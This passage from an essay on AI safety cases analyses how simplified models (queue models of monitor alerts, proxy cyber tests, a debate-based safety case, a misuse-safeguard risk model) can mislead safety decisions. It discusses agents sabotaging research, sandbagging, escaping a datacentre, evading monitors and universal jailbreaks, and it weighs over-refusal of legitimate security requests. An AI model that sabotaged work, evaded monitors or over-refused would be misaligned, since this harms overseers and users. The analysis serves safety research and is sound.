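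Another of Sullivan and Khalifa's examples, Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, is closer to a threat model. Two types of people live on a grid, and anyone moves to the nearest free space if fewer than 30% of their neighbours are of their own type. The grid ends up segregated, which suggests that even mild preferences can segregate a city. But Sullivan and Khalifa point out that researchers needed data on real people's preferences to show that this happens in actual cities. A threat model can make a route to harm just as vivid, but its developer still needs evidence about whether attackers would take that route or another.

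Elgin replies to such critics that people often cannot extract the truths and throw away the model, because the model may be their only reason for believing those truths. Adding a cautious phrase does not always help either. "As an idealisation, pV = nRT" may well be true, but nobody can use it to calculate a pressure.

Rice holds that an idealised model distorts its target as a whole and cannot be divided into accurate and inaccurate parts. He thinks the distortion is justified because it lets scientists apply mathematical techniques. In the gas derivation, for example, Z is proportional to V<sup>N</sup> only if there are no forces between the molecules, and the rest of the derivation depends on that proportionality. In *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, Rice (2018) gives another justification, that very different systems can show the same large-scale pattern. A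 model may get that pattern right even if it misdescribes the details of every system that shows it.

Sullivan and Khalifa seem to be right about gases, because physicists can compare the simple equation with an accurate one. Rice's objection matters more for safety cases, where developers rarely have an accurate model of attackers. Developers cannot defend a threat model just by listing the parts that are true. They need evidence that the conclusions they draw from it are correct.

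Users also need some way to tell a helpful falsehood from a misleading one. Roman Frigg and James Nguyen, in an exchange with Elgin, suggest that a model has a key, like the key to a map, for translating its features into claims about the world. With the right key, users can learn something true from a model that is literally false. For example, textbook diagrams usually show the Earth's orbit as a long ellipse, although it is almost a circle. A student who knows how to read the diagram learns that the orbit is an ellipse, but one who takes the proportions literally will wrongly conclude that the Earth comes much closer to the sun at some times of year than at others.

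Scientists rarely write the key down because students absorb it during training. Elgin objects that a model can also reveal something unexpected that no key covers. That is a good point about discovery, but a safety case also has to serve managers and regulators who lack this training. Its writer should therefore state which conclusions readers may and may not draw from each model.

### How Elgin's idea entered safety cases

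In *Understanding* (April 2026), Robin Bloomfield brought Elgin's account into safety engineering. Bloomfield worried that people could produce safety documents ever faster, partly with AI, without anyone understanding the system they described. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a safety case as a way to demonstrate understanding, and Bloomfield argues that reviewers should be able to assess that understanding directly.

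Hazard analyses, system diagrams and risk models all simplify and leave things out, so Bloomfield asks whether they are "true enough" for their purpose. He connects Elgin's terms to Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases that he developed with John Rushby. In this method, felicitous falsehoods appear in the assumptions of models and in how a case splits up its claims, and side-claims have to justify these falsehoods. Evidence tethers the case to reality, and Bloomfield considers a coherent account without this tether "a delusion". The search for defeaters keeps the case open to revision.

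Bloomfield proposes two new documents. An Understanding Basis explains why the available understanding is enough for a particular decision. He intends it to complement the safety case, not replace it. In a Personal Understanding Statement, the people involved set out what they themselves understand.

However, Bloomfield broadens Elgin's idea. Elgin's notion of acceptance applies when the aim is cognitive, but Bloomfield's glossary defines a commitment as an obligation to treat something as true enough "for reasoning and action". Deploying an AI system is an action with practical aims, and a falsehood that is good enough for understanding may not be good enough for those aims.

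### Sorting the simplifications

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, turned these ideas into a procedure in August 2026. The analyst first writes out the substitutions, assumptions and side-claims in a safety case, many of which are usually implicit. The analyst then picks out candidates for the title of felicitous falsehood and gives each one of three verdicts:

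- **Felicitous falsehood:** a deliberately inaccurate representation that increases understanding because it departs from the truth. It exposes a structure, relationship or mechanism that would otherwise be hard to see.
- **Useful assumption:** a statement that people accept so that they can get on with the analysis or decision. It is useful for this whether or not it turns out to be true.
- **Defeater:** a doubt that could undo a claim. The analyst raises one when the argument depends on the candidate without enough evidence for it.

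The procedure is demanding: in a trial on an invented robotics company, none of the four candidates qualified as a felicitous falsehood.

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to manage its customers' servers. A monitor alerts a human reviewer when the agent does something suspicious, and the reviewer decides whether to stop it. The agent would need at least 15 minutes to do serious damage, so the safety case includes the claim that the reviewer will deal with 99.9% of alerts within that time. It contains three simplifications to sort.

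| Simplification | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts arrive independently of one another, at a steady average rate | Felicitous falsehood | The company knows it is false, but it shows how delays depend on spare capacity |
| The supplier will not change the monitor for three months | Useful assumption | It may be true, and it lets the company analyse a single version |
| Every damaging action triggers an alert | Defeater | The company has no evidence for it, and the reviewer cannot stop what the monitor misses |

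The assumption that alerts arrive in a steady stream comes from a standard model of queues, which also simplifies how review times vary. If *a* alerts arrive per hour and the reviewer can clear *c* per hour, the average delay is 1/(*c* − *a*) hours. For a reviewer who can clear 60 an hour, the average delay is two minutes when 30 alerts arrive per hour, ten minutes when 54 arrive, and an hour when 59 arrive. The company learns that a few more alerts can overwhelm a reviewer who is already busy. A complete log of last month's alerts would be more accurate, but this relationship would be hard to see in it.

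These verdicts can overlap, although Barrett and colleagues present them as alternatives. "Felicitous falsehood" and "useful assumption" describe what a simplification contributes, while a defeater is a doubt about whether the argument can rely on it. So a simplification can teach people something important and still be open to a defeater.

### How a good lesson can support a false conclusion

In the queue model, for example, the share of alerts that take longer than *t* hours is e<sup>−(*c* − *a*)*t*</sup>. The company expects 30 alerts an hour, so the share that take longer than 15 minutes is e<sup>−7.5</sup>, or about one in 1,800. This is well below the one in 1,000 that the safety case allows.

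Now suppose that copies of the agent run on many servers, and that a routine software update confuses them all once a day. The monitor raises 120 alerts at once. The other alerts are spread over the day, and the average is still 30 an hour, or 720 a day. The reviewer takes alerts in order, at about one a minute, and reaches only about 15 of the 120 in time. At least 105 of the day's 720 alerts, or about one in seven, are late.

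What the company learned about spare capacity was correct, and it explains why the burst does so much harm. The company's evidence was also correct, since the average rate of alerts is exactly what it expected. The model helped its managers understand the review process better, but they would be badly mistaken to conclude from it that 99.9% of alerts will receive attention in time.

Elgin could fairly answer that this is a misuse of the model, since Elgin accepts using a false model only where its divergence from the truth does not matter. But the managers need to know whether the divergence matters before they deploy the agent, and they cannot learn that from the model's success as a teaching aid.

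Elgin similarly distinguishes inquiry from criminal trials. American courts exclude some kinds of evidence and require proof beyond reasonable doubt because they would rather let guilty people go free than convict the innocent. Jurors may therefore be justified in believing that a defendant is guilty and still have to acquit. Elgin concludes that a trial is a poor guide to what people should accept when their aims are purely cognitive. A safety case is more like a trial than pure inquiry, since approving a dangerous system is usually a worse mistake than delaying a safe one.

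Barrett and colleagues face a related problem. They require felicitous falsehoods to be true enough for the decision being made, but they also define a sound argument as one whose steps are all justified well enough to accept as true. An argument that includes the step "alerts arrive independently" cannot meet this standard, because the company knows that step is false.

### The missing premise

The company can solve this problem by removing the premise that alerts arrive independently. It should instead claim that, for this reviewer and this workload, the queue model correctly shows whether 99.9% of alerts will receive attention within 15 minutes. That claim can be true even though the model is false, so its probability need not be zero, and the company can weigh it alongside the other uncertain claims in the safety case.

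The new premise needs its own support, which the company could provide by showing that the distortion does not affect this conclusion. It could take a year of real alerts, including bursts, and calculate how long each would have waited. If fewer than one in 1,000 would have been late even in the worst week, assuming a steady stream does not undermine this claim. The assumption might still distort another claim, such as how many reviewers the company needs at night, so the company would have to check that separately.

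The company could also show that the distortion biases the conclusion in a known direction. For example, if the model has one reviewer but two are always on duty, this simplification makes the delays look longer than they are. It does not cancel out the effect of bursts, which make the real delays longer than those in the model.

Not everyone who approves the deployment needs to follow the algebra. Barrett and colleagues suggest that decision-makers keep a register of what they do not understand and record whether the decision depends on each item. A manager could safely not know how to derive the queue formula, but the decision does depend on whether a burst of alerts could make the conclusion false. A manager who does not understand that has to resolve the doubt, rely on someone whose judgement they have good reason to trust, or refuse to decide.

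Past alerts cannot rule out a larger burst next year. Engineers can also change the system so that the model's errors matter less, an option scientists usually lack. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, notes that engineers adjust the world to make it tractable and add guards that keep a system within safe limits. The company could program its servers to hold back any further suspicious action once five alerts are waiting. The reviewer can usually clear five alerts in about five minutes, so the queue model could be badly wrong about bursts without endangering the 15-minute claim.

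## When does a simplification err on the safe side?

A simplification errs on the safe side if it can make the estimated risk too high but not too low. Engineers call such a simplification conservative. A developer who relies on one needs to know only the direction of its error, not the size.

Let R be the true risk of deploying a system, M the risk according to the model, and T the threshold, the highest risk that the decision-maker will accept. A model is conservative under stated conditions if R is never above M while those conditions hold. If M is also below the threshold, then

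R ≤ M < T

and the true risk is below the threshold too, however false the model is. Suppose a developer expects at most 100 people a year to attempt a certain fraud with an AI system's help, and each success would cost the victim at most £10,000. The developer has no idea how many attempts will succeed, so the model assumes that all of them will. The modelled loss is £1 million a year. If the threshold is £2 million, the loss is acceptable, even though the assumption about success is almost certainly false.

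A conservative model can support a decision to deploy, but a high estimate from one is weak evidence that the system is dangerous. If the threshold were £500,000, the model would not show that the system is too dangerous, because the true loss could be £20,000 or £900,000.

"R is never above M" is a claim about the world, and calling an assumption conservative is not evidence for that claim. Part of it needs no evidence, because the assumption that every attempt succeeds cannot be too optimistic. But the limits of 100 people and £10,000 could both be too low, so the developer has to defend them.

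To defend a simplification as conservative, the developer usually has to show that the risk never falls as the simplified quantity gets worse, and that the model's value for that quantity is at least as bad as the real one. The queue model with a single reviewer, for example, is not conservative about staffing if nobody is on duty at night.

### Pessimistic and realistic models of nuclear accidents

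Nuclear engineers have used both deliberately pessimistic models and realistic ones. In deterministic safety analysis, they choose an accident, calculate how the plant would respond and compare the result with a limit. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), the aim is to confirm that the plant's equipment and operators can keep releases of radioactive material below acceptable limits.

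In one standard accident, a pipe breaks and the reactor loses the water that cools its fuel. US regulations require, among other things, that the metal tubes around the fuel stay below 1,204°C. An analyst who uses the conservative method normally assumes that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power, that the fuel gives off 20% more heat after shutdown than a standard curve from 1971 predicts, and that the most important single piece of safety equipment fails. If the calculated temperature is still below the limit, the analyst concludes that the real one would be too.

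Engineers combined conservative computer codes with conservative inputs in early licensing calculations partly because the physics was complicated, computers were limited and data were scarce (D’Auria, 2010, *IAEA SSG-2 Deterministic Safety Analysis for NPP*). As experiments and codes improved, many countries moved towards realistic calculations with an evaluation of their uncertainty, especially for accidents in which the reactor loses coolant. Engineers call this "best estimate plus uncertainty".

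In a common version, the analyst gives each uncertain input a range of plausible values, draws a value for each at random and runs the realistic code. The analyst does this 59 times and compares the highest temperature with the limit. Fifty-nine runs are enough for the analyst to be 95% confident that the highest result is at or above the 95th percentile, the temperature that only one run in 20 would exceed. Each run has a 95% chance of falling below that temperature, so the chance that all 59 do is 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or just under 5%.

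This method takes more work than the conservative one, because the analyst has to justify a range for every important input. In return, engineers learn roughly how much margin the plant has. A pessimistic calculation might give 1,150°C when the real temperature would be 800°C, and nobody could tell from the result how much the pessimistic assumptions had added. Such a calculation can also misrepresent the order and timing of events.

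US regulators have accepted best-estimate calculations with quantified uncertainty since 1988, but the conservative method remains in use. The IAEA allows combinations of the two. Even when analysts use a realistic code and quantify its uncertainty, they normally keep pessimistic assumptions about which safety systems will work. For accidents more severe than those the plant's designers planned for, several countries use best estimates. This makes sense because operators need a realistic picture when choosing how to respond. If a pessimistic model shows the fuel melting within an hour when it would really take six, operators might release radioactive steam that they could have contained.

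Like the early nuclear engineers, AI developers today have little data and no trusted code to run 59 times, which is a reason to use pessimistic assumptions. But the early engineers knew the physics of heat, so they usually knew which assumptions were pessimistic, while AI developers often have to argue that theirs are.

### What a proxy task can rule out

The inability argument in the cyber template depends on proxy tasks, which stand in for attacks that nobody can safely stage. A proxy task errs on the safe side if it is easier than the real attack, meaning that any system able to carry out the attack could also do the proxy. A system that cannot do the proxy therefore cannot carry out the attack. If the system passes, the developer loses this argument for safety but has not learned that the system is dangerous.

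| The proxy task | The system fails | The system passes |
|---|---|---|
| Easier than the real activity | Good evidence that it cannot do the real thing | Leaves the question open |
| Harder than the real activity | Leaves the question open | Good evidence that it can do the real thing |
| Easier in some respects, harder in others | Someone has to argue about each difference | Someone has to argue about each difference |

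The entries for failure assume that the testers got the most out of the system and that it was not sandbagging.

Capture-the-flag challenges look easier than real attacks, but some may be harder. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, lists their weaknesses as a lack of realism, limited complexity and a poor representation of defensive monitoring. Limited complexity and weak monitoring both make a challenge easier, but a lack of realism could make it easier or harder. For example, a challenge might depend on an obscure trick with a cipher, while a real attacker gets in by persuading an employee to reveal a password. An AI system that fails the challenge might still be very good at persuasion.

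Very hard proxies have the opposite weakness. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on challenges that use real software and are grouped by predicted difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest group, "Elite". Those Elite failures are weak evidence of safety, since an attacker can do plenty of damage without Elite skills. The 52 additional solutions are more informative, because they came from tests on real software.

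### A test network with nobody defending it

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test on 1 December 2026 that was easier than a real attack in some respects and harder in others. The test used Zero Energy, AISI's simulation of the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. An AI system started on a machine that could reach the network, but it had no account there. It had to recover a scrambled copy of the administrator's password from the research department's part of the network. Compared with an earlier, weakly defended network, Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

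AISI tested three OpenAI systems with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes how the test differed from real conditions. Software on the network responded automatically to some threats, but no security team watched for intruders, and no person or AI system responded to incidents. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines lacked the latest security patches. A mistake in the router's settings also let the AI systems reach protected services without first breaking into the outer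 machines. These differences made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company.

Other features may have made the network harder to attack. It had no real users to deceive and none of the neglected old equipment that most companies accumulate. AISI also noted that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy were only 78%, it would have had about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so its true rate is probably higher. But the network had no security team, so nobody measured whether the model could avoid a team's attention. More runs without defenders would not show how often it would succeed with defenders present.

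An exercise by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) suggests that leaving defenders out of a test matters a great deal for some networks and hardly at all for others. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes two simultaneous attacks by CISA staff using similar methods. The first organisation had security teams but noticed nothing, and the attackers reached three sensitive business systems. For an organisation like this, a test without defenders may be only a slight simplification. The second organisation isolated each affected workstation within 2 to 20 minutes and cut off the attackers, so people inside it had to let them back in for the exercise to continue. An AI system that needs 15 hours would have to go unnoticed there for much longer than CISA's staff did.

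Success on Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that the Astra systems threaten networks that have strong technical controls but nobody watching, though their threat to actively defended networks remains uncertain. This evidence is enough for some purposes. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both systems as "Critical". OpenAI defines that level partly as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal, and the definition does not require the targets to have human defenders. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their risks, which was reasonable because a warning needs less proof than a claim of safety.

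A developer making an inability argument could not conclude from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy that it would also have failed against the first organisation in CISA's exercise. Zero Energy had no defenders, but its passwords were harder to obtain. The organisation had a web application with default passwords and kept other passwords in readable files.

### Two assumptions in a safety case built on debate

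A developer also needs to know what happens if an assumption is false. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on one assumption whose failure would mainly make the AI system less useful and another whose failure could make it dangerous. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the datacentre.

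The developer trains the agent through debate. One copy, the prover, supports an answer by breaking it into smaller claims. Another copy, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The rewards should make honest answers the best strategy for both. Ideally, human judges would examine every possible argument and counterargument, but that would take far too much work, so debate approximates the result they would reach.

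Debate is an approximation, so its probabilities differ slightly from the ideal ones. The stability assumption is that these small differences do not change the final answer. If the assumption fails for a question, the debate protocol returns no answer. Buhl and colleagues therefore regard stability as necessary for usefulness but not directly for safety. If it failed for most questions, the agent would be safe but not very useful.

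This reasoning assumes that having no answer is safe, which is usually true for a research question. But if the company needs to know whether a new safeguard works, its staff may guess or ask a less trustworthy system instead. The developer should check what people will do when the agent gives no answer.

The other assumption is that the company can tolerate a small number of errors. Debate training is supposed to limit the agent's errors, not eliminate them. Suppose the agent makes one error per 1,000 actions and takes 1,000 actions in each run. If errors occur independently, about 63% of runs will contain at least one, so the assumption fails if sabotage takes only one error rather than many.

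Buhl and colleagues make this part of the argument pessimistic by treating every error as the most harmful one available to the agent. This helps because the developer cannot tell which errors the human judges will miss. But the developer still has to show that the most harmful available action is tolerable. The sketch also suggests a mathematical version in which, apart from a constant factor, the total loss over N decisions is at most

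ρk√N + ρε′N

Here ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, k is the delay before retraining and ε′ is the error rate training achieves. Both terms contain ρ, so if one bad decision can do 1,000 times as much damage as the developer thought, the true limit on the loss is also 1,000 times higher. Buhl and colleagues say that their assumption about tolerable errors probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. A developer with limited time should therefore gather evidence for that assumption before working on stability.

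### How a pessimistic model can underestimate risk

A choice that is pessimistic about one route to harm can be optimistic about another. For example, a safety team might call a monitor conservative if it flags every ambiguous event, because it will miss fewer attacks, but it also gives analysts more false alarms. At the organisation that failed to notice CISA's attackers, thousands of false alarms from normal business hid the alerts the attackers set off. Analysts dismissed one genuine alert as false because they couldn't work out who owned the server.

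Nuclear analysts face a similar problem with small leaks. If they assume that the reactor was running at higher power, the peak temperature they calculate may be too low. The assumption seems pessimistic because there is more heat to remove, but the extra heat also boils more water, and the froth of steam and water can rise higher and cool more of the fuel.

Pessimistic parts can also combine into an optimistic whole. Suppose a developer wants to show that the research agent will commit sabotage in fewer than one in 10,000 runs. The agent makes one error per run on average, but the developer assumes two. Sabotage takes at least 12 errors in the same run, but the developer assumes that ten are enough. Both choices exaggerate the risk. The developer then treats errors as independent and calculates the chance of ten or more:

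P(10 or more errors) ≈ e<sup>−2</sup>(2<sup>10</sup>/10! + 2<sup>11</sup>/11! + …) ≈ 0.00005

This is about one in 20,000, comfortably below the threshold.

Now suppose that the human judges share a blind spot on a topic that comes up in one run out of 50. The agent makes 20 errors in that run and 30 in the other 49 combined. The average is still one error per run, so the developer's assumption about the average remains pessimistic. But the agent can commit sabotage in one run out of 50, about 400 times as often as the model predicts. The independence assumption was optimistic, and it affected the result much more than the two pessimistic choices did.

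The developer could calculate a limit without assuming that errors are independent. If the average is at most two errors per run, no more than one run in five can contain ten or more, because a larger share would push the average above two. But this limit is 2,000 times the threshold. To justify deployment, the developer would need evidence about how errors cluster, such as tests on topics where human judges tend to make the same mistake. Resetting the datacentre addresses another concern of Buhl and colleagues, that errors could add up across runs if the agent interferes with the reset or coordinates with later copies of itself. It does not solve the clustering problem, because all 20 errors occur within one run.

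A pessimistic model can also omit a route to harm. Zero Energy had no real users, so an analyst could not use it to estimate the risk of an AI system deceiving employees, however pessimistic the rest of the analysis. In CISA's exercise, the attackers got into the first organisation by sending fraudulent emails from an internal address, which gave them access to four workstations. In the debate sketch, the developer considers false research papers, malicious code and the agent's escape from the datacentre, and a side-claim that these are all the relevant dangers rests on expert analysis. Extra pessimism about malicious code might leave enough margin to cover an unlisted danger, but the developer has no reason to count on it.

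### What caution costs

Conservative simplifications lead to needless refusals. In August 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the system had reached the Critical level. It later trained Astra to refuse a broader range of "dual use" requests, which could serve defence or attack, from users it had flagged as potentially high-risk. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a clear improvement, but it does not measure how often Astra refuses legitimate requests.

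A stricter refusal rule can cause many needless refusals if most requests are harmless. Suppose users make 100,000 requests about computer security, of which 100 are malicious. The stricter rule raises the refusal rate from 80% to 95% for malicious requests, and from 1% to 5% for legitimate ones. It stops 15 more malicious requests and refuses almost 4,000 more legitimate ones. This may be worthwhile if each malicious request could cause a disaster. But some of the legitimate users will be trying to repair vulnerable software, and refusing them could leave it open to attack for longer. The stricter rule would then be a conservative choice for limiting the AI system's help to attackers, but not for keeping the software secure.

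Pessimistic estimates can also put risks in the wrong order if some are more pessimistic than others. Suppose the true yearly risk from stolen passwords is 0.5% and the risk from an exotic attack on hardware is 0.01%. The developer has good data on passwords and estimates 0.6%, but knows little about the hardware attack and estimates 1% to be safe. Both estimates are conservative, but a manager who ranks the risks by them will spend money on hardware first, although stolen passwords are 50 times as likely to cause harm.

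Preparing for the worst case also takes effort and makes a system less useful. In the debate sketch, the agent works offline, sends back its results for repeated checks and loses its working environment after every run. These precautions make sense if the agent might be scheming skilfully, but if it is merely careless, the developer might prevent more harm by putting the same effort into better checks for ordinary mistakes.

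A developer can limit these drawbacks by using separate estimates for separate decisions. The safety team could use a conservative estimate to decide whether to deploy the system, and best estimates with uncertainty ranges to decide which safeguard to improve next. If the conservative estimate exceeds the threshold, the best estimates can help the team decide which pessimistic assumption to investigate first. The team should relax that assumption only if the evidence supports a lower value, not because the developer wants to release the system.

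## How does an error in a model reach the conclusion?

An error in a model changes the conclusion of a safety case if correcting it would move the estimated risk across the threshold for acceptable risk. The error may be a wrong number, a wrong structure or a missing route to harm. A developer can look for wrong numbers by trying other numbers, and for a wrong structure by building the model another way. A missing route is harder to find because nothing in the model represents it.

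The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides uncertainty in much the same way. In its 2017 guidance, it expects plant operators to describe an uncertain number, such as how often a pump fails, with a range of values and their probabilities. Where experts disagree about how to model something, such as how a pump's seals behave without cooling, operators check whether a different model would change the result. If the assessment leaves out a known danger, such as earthquakes, they can add it or use a conservative estimate to show that it is insignificant. For dangers that nobody has thought of, the NRC relies on other protections, such as safety margins.

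An omission can matter more than any of the numbers in a model. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The explosion was 15 megatons, not the 4 to 8 that the designers had predicted, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Better measurements of the reactions already in the model would not have revealed the mistake.

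### A model of safeguards against misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* contains a model simple enough to show how each kind of error works. It concerns an AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that safeguards keep the risk added by the assistant below a threshold.

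The developer first pays a red team, people who try to bypass the safeguards, to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The time this takes is one input to the model. The table lists all the inputs, with invented values for a simplified example.

| Input | Source | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, attempts per year | Experts | 50 |
| *D*, harm per successful attempt | Experts | £100 million |
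| *T*, time an attacker will spend | Experts | 4 months on average |
| *p*<sub>none</sub>(*t*), chance of success after time *t* without the assistant | Experts | Rises by 0.1 percentage points a month |
| *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*t*), the same with an unprotected assistant | Experts, using capability tests | Rises by 0.9 points a month |
| *Q*, requests an attacker makes to an unprotected assistant | Experts, using capability tests | 10 a month |
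| *E*(*r*), time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards | Red team | 0.2 months per request |

The yearly risk in any scenario is the number of attempts, times the harm from each success, times the average chance of success:

R = aD ∫ p(t) f<sub>T</sub>(t) dt

Here f<sub>T</sub> describes how the time that attackers will spend varies from one to another. The assistant's "uplift" is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant:

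U = R<sub>post</sub> − R<sub>none</sub>

One more equation brings in the safeguards:

p<sub>post</sub>(r/Q + E(r)) = p<sub>pre</sub>(r/Q)

In the example, safeguards delay attackers without changing what they do. Ten requests take an attacker one month with an unprotected assistant. Getting them past the safeguards takes another two months, so the same progress takes three months and the chance of success rises by only 0.3 points a month.

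Since the chance rises steadily, its average is the monthly rise times four months. The risk without the assistant is 50 × £100 million × 0.1% × 4, or £20 million a year. It would be £180 million with an unprotected assistant, and it is £60 million with safeguards. The uplift from the safeguarded assistant is therefore £40 million. If the threshold is £50 million, the developer can deploy the assistant.

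### What changing the numbers can reveal

In a sensitivity analysis, the developer changes the inputs and checks whether the conclusion changes. Suppose the red team was less skilled than real attackers, and the safeguards only double the time an attack takes. The risk with safeguards is then £90 million and the uplift is £70 million, so the developer should not deploy. The conclusion changes if the safeguards multiply the attack time by less than about 2.6.

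The number of attempts matters less. If experts are confident that it is between 40 and 60, the uplift is between £32 million and £48 million, which is below the threshold. The developer would learn more from hiring a better red team than from asking more experts about the number of attempts.

Several numbers in a model may be wrong at once. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, ask experts for a range for each number and draw values from it at random, as nuclear engineers do in best-estimate calculations. This Monte Carlo simulation produces a range of possible losses with their probabilities. For the related cyber models, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used nine cybersecurity experts' estimates of how much AI helps attackers. Many of the estimates have to come from expert judgement because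 there is little data on harm from AI so far.

Drawing each number separately can understate the risk. The NRC warns that if two estimates come from the same data, their errors are linked. Suppose a developer tests two monitors with one small set of simulated attacks, and concludes that each monitor misses either none or 20% of real attacks, with equal probability. Each misses 10% on average, and multiplying these averages suggests that 1% of attacks get past both. But a misleading test set would mislead the developer about both monitors, so either both miss nothing or both miss 20%. In the second case, 4% of attacks get past both. The average across the two cases is 2%, twice the first estimate, even if the monitors fail independently on any given attack.

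### How long the developer has to react

The example safety case also depends on how quickly the developer responds when safeguards fail. To check whether the placeholder response time of one month is fast enough, the paper simulates a sudden "universal jailbreak", a method that gets round the safeguards for any request. In the simulation, the yearly rate of harm takes three months to rise above the threshold, so a developer who responds within one month has two months to spare.

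The conclusion is wrong if the whole response takes more than three months, so it matters when the one-month target begins. A footnote includes the time needed to notice the problem, but the safety case's formal claim measures the month only from when the developer has identified the growing risk. If the developer takes ten weeks to notice the jailbreak and then a month to fix it, the risk will have crossed the threshold even though the developer met the formal target. The conclusion is also wrong if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, as the paper acknowledges.

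The three-month delay also depends on the shape of the success curve. If attackers need months to prepare, the developer has time to react. But in the simplified example, the chance of success rises steadily from the first day, so the rate of harm would jump from £60 million to £180 million a year as soon as the safeguards failed, and the developer could not react fast enough to keep it below the threshold. If the threshold applied to the year's total instead, each month without safeguards would add £10 million, and the uplift would reach £50 million after exactly one month.

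### What changing the numbers cannot reveal

The model has six stated assumptions, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". One is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. The model therefore uses the same number of attempts with and without the assistant.

Assuming the same number of attempts with and without the assistant is a choice of structure, and a sensitivity analysis that keeps the structure will not test it. The developer tried 60 attempts in both scenarios, got an uplift of £48 million, and found that safe. But suppose there would be 50 attempts without the assistant, and ten more people try because it is released. The risk with safeguards is then £72 million and the risk without the assistant is still £20 million, so the uplift is £52 million.

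To find such an error, the developer has to build a second model with separate numbers of attempts. This works if someone doubts the original structure and can think of an alternative. The boundary between a wrong number and a wrong structure also depends partly on how someone writes the model. Once the model has two separate inputs for attempts, the question is whether their values are right.

Neither method can detect a route to harm that the model leaves out. The example safety case includes the claim that the assistant can push risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one specified pathway. The evidence for this claim is experts' assessment of the capability tests. Suppose the experts overlooked experienced criminals, and the assistant's help to them adds £30 million a year, bringing the true uplift to £70 million. Trying every plausible value for every input would not reveal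 this, because all the inputs describe novices. A second model of novices would not reveal it either.

If somebody points out that the model omits experienced criminals, the developer can add them or put an upper limit on the harm they could do. Until then, the only protection is the £10 million margin between the estimate and the threshold, and nobody can say whether that is enough. A Monte Carlo simulation can make matters worse if readers take its range of results for the full uncertainty, because the range covers only the uncertainty that the modellers put in.

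### Adding the chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues propose a way to allow for mistakes that nobody has found. Let X be the event that a catastrophe occurs, and let A be the statement that the argument for safety is sound. If X occurs, then A is either true or false, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, times the probability of the other given the first. Writing P(X | A) for the probability of X given A, this gives

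P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A report that puts the risk at one in a billion provides only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose the chance that the argument is flawed is one in 1,000, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure. Lowering the stated figure would hardly change this risk. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup> that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. Even with that figure, the same two values for a flawed argument would still give a risk of one in a million.

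This matters for AI because some proposed risk limits are very low. The yearly limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch for a frontier AI system is one in ten million, so a risk of one in a million would be ten times that limit. For larger risks the correction is negligible, since adding one in a million to an estimated risk of 10% makes no practical difference.

A sound argument, in this formula, can still contain a false model. Ord and colleagues require the model only to be adequate for the question, so idealisation does not make P(A) zero. They split P(A) into the chance that the background theory is adequate, the chance that the model is adequate given the theory, and the chance that the calculations are correct:

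P(A) = P(T) P(M | T) P(C)

In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the flow of heat to estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. This was a failure of theory, because he did not know about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat. The Castle Bravo nuclear test is an example of a failure in the model instead.

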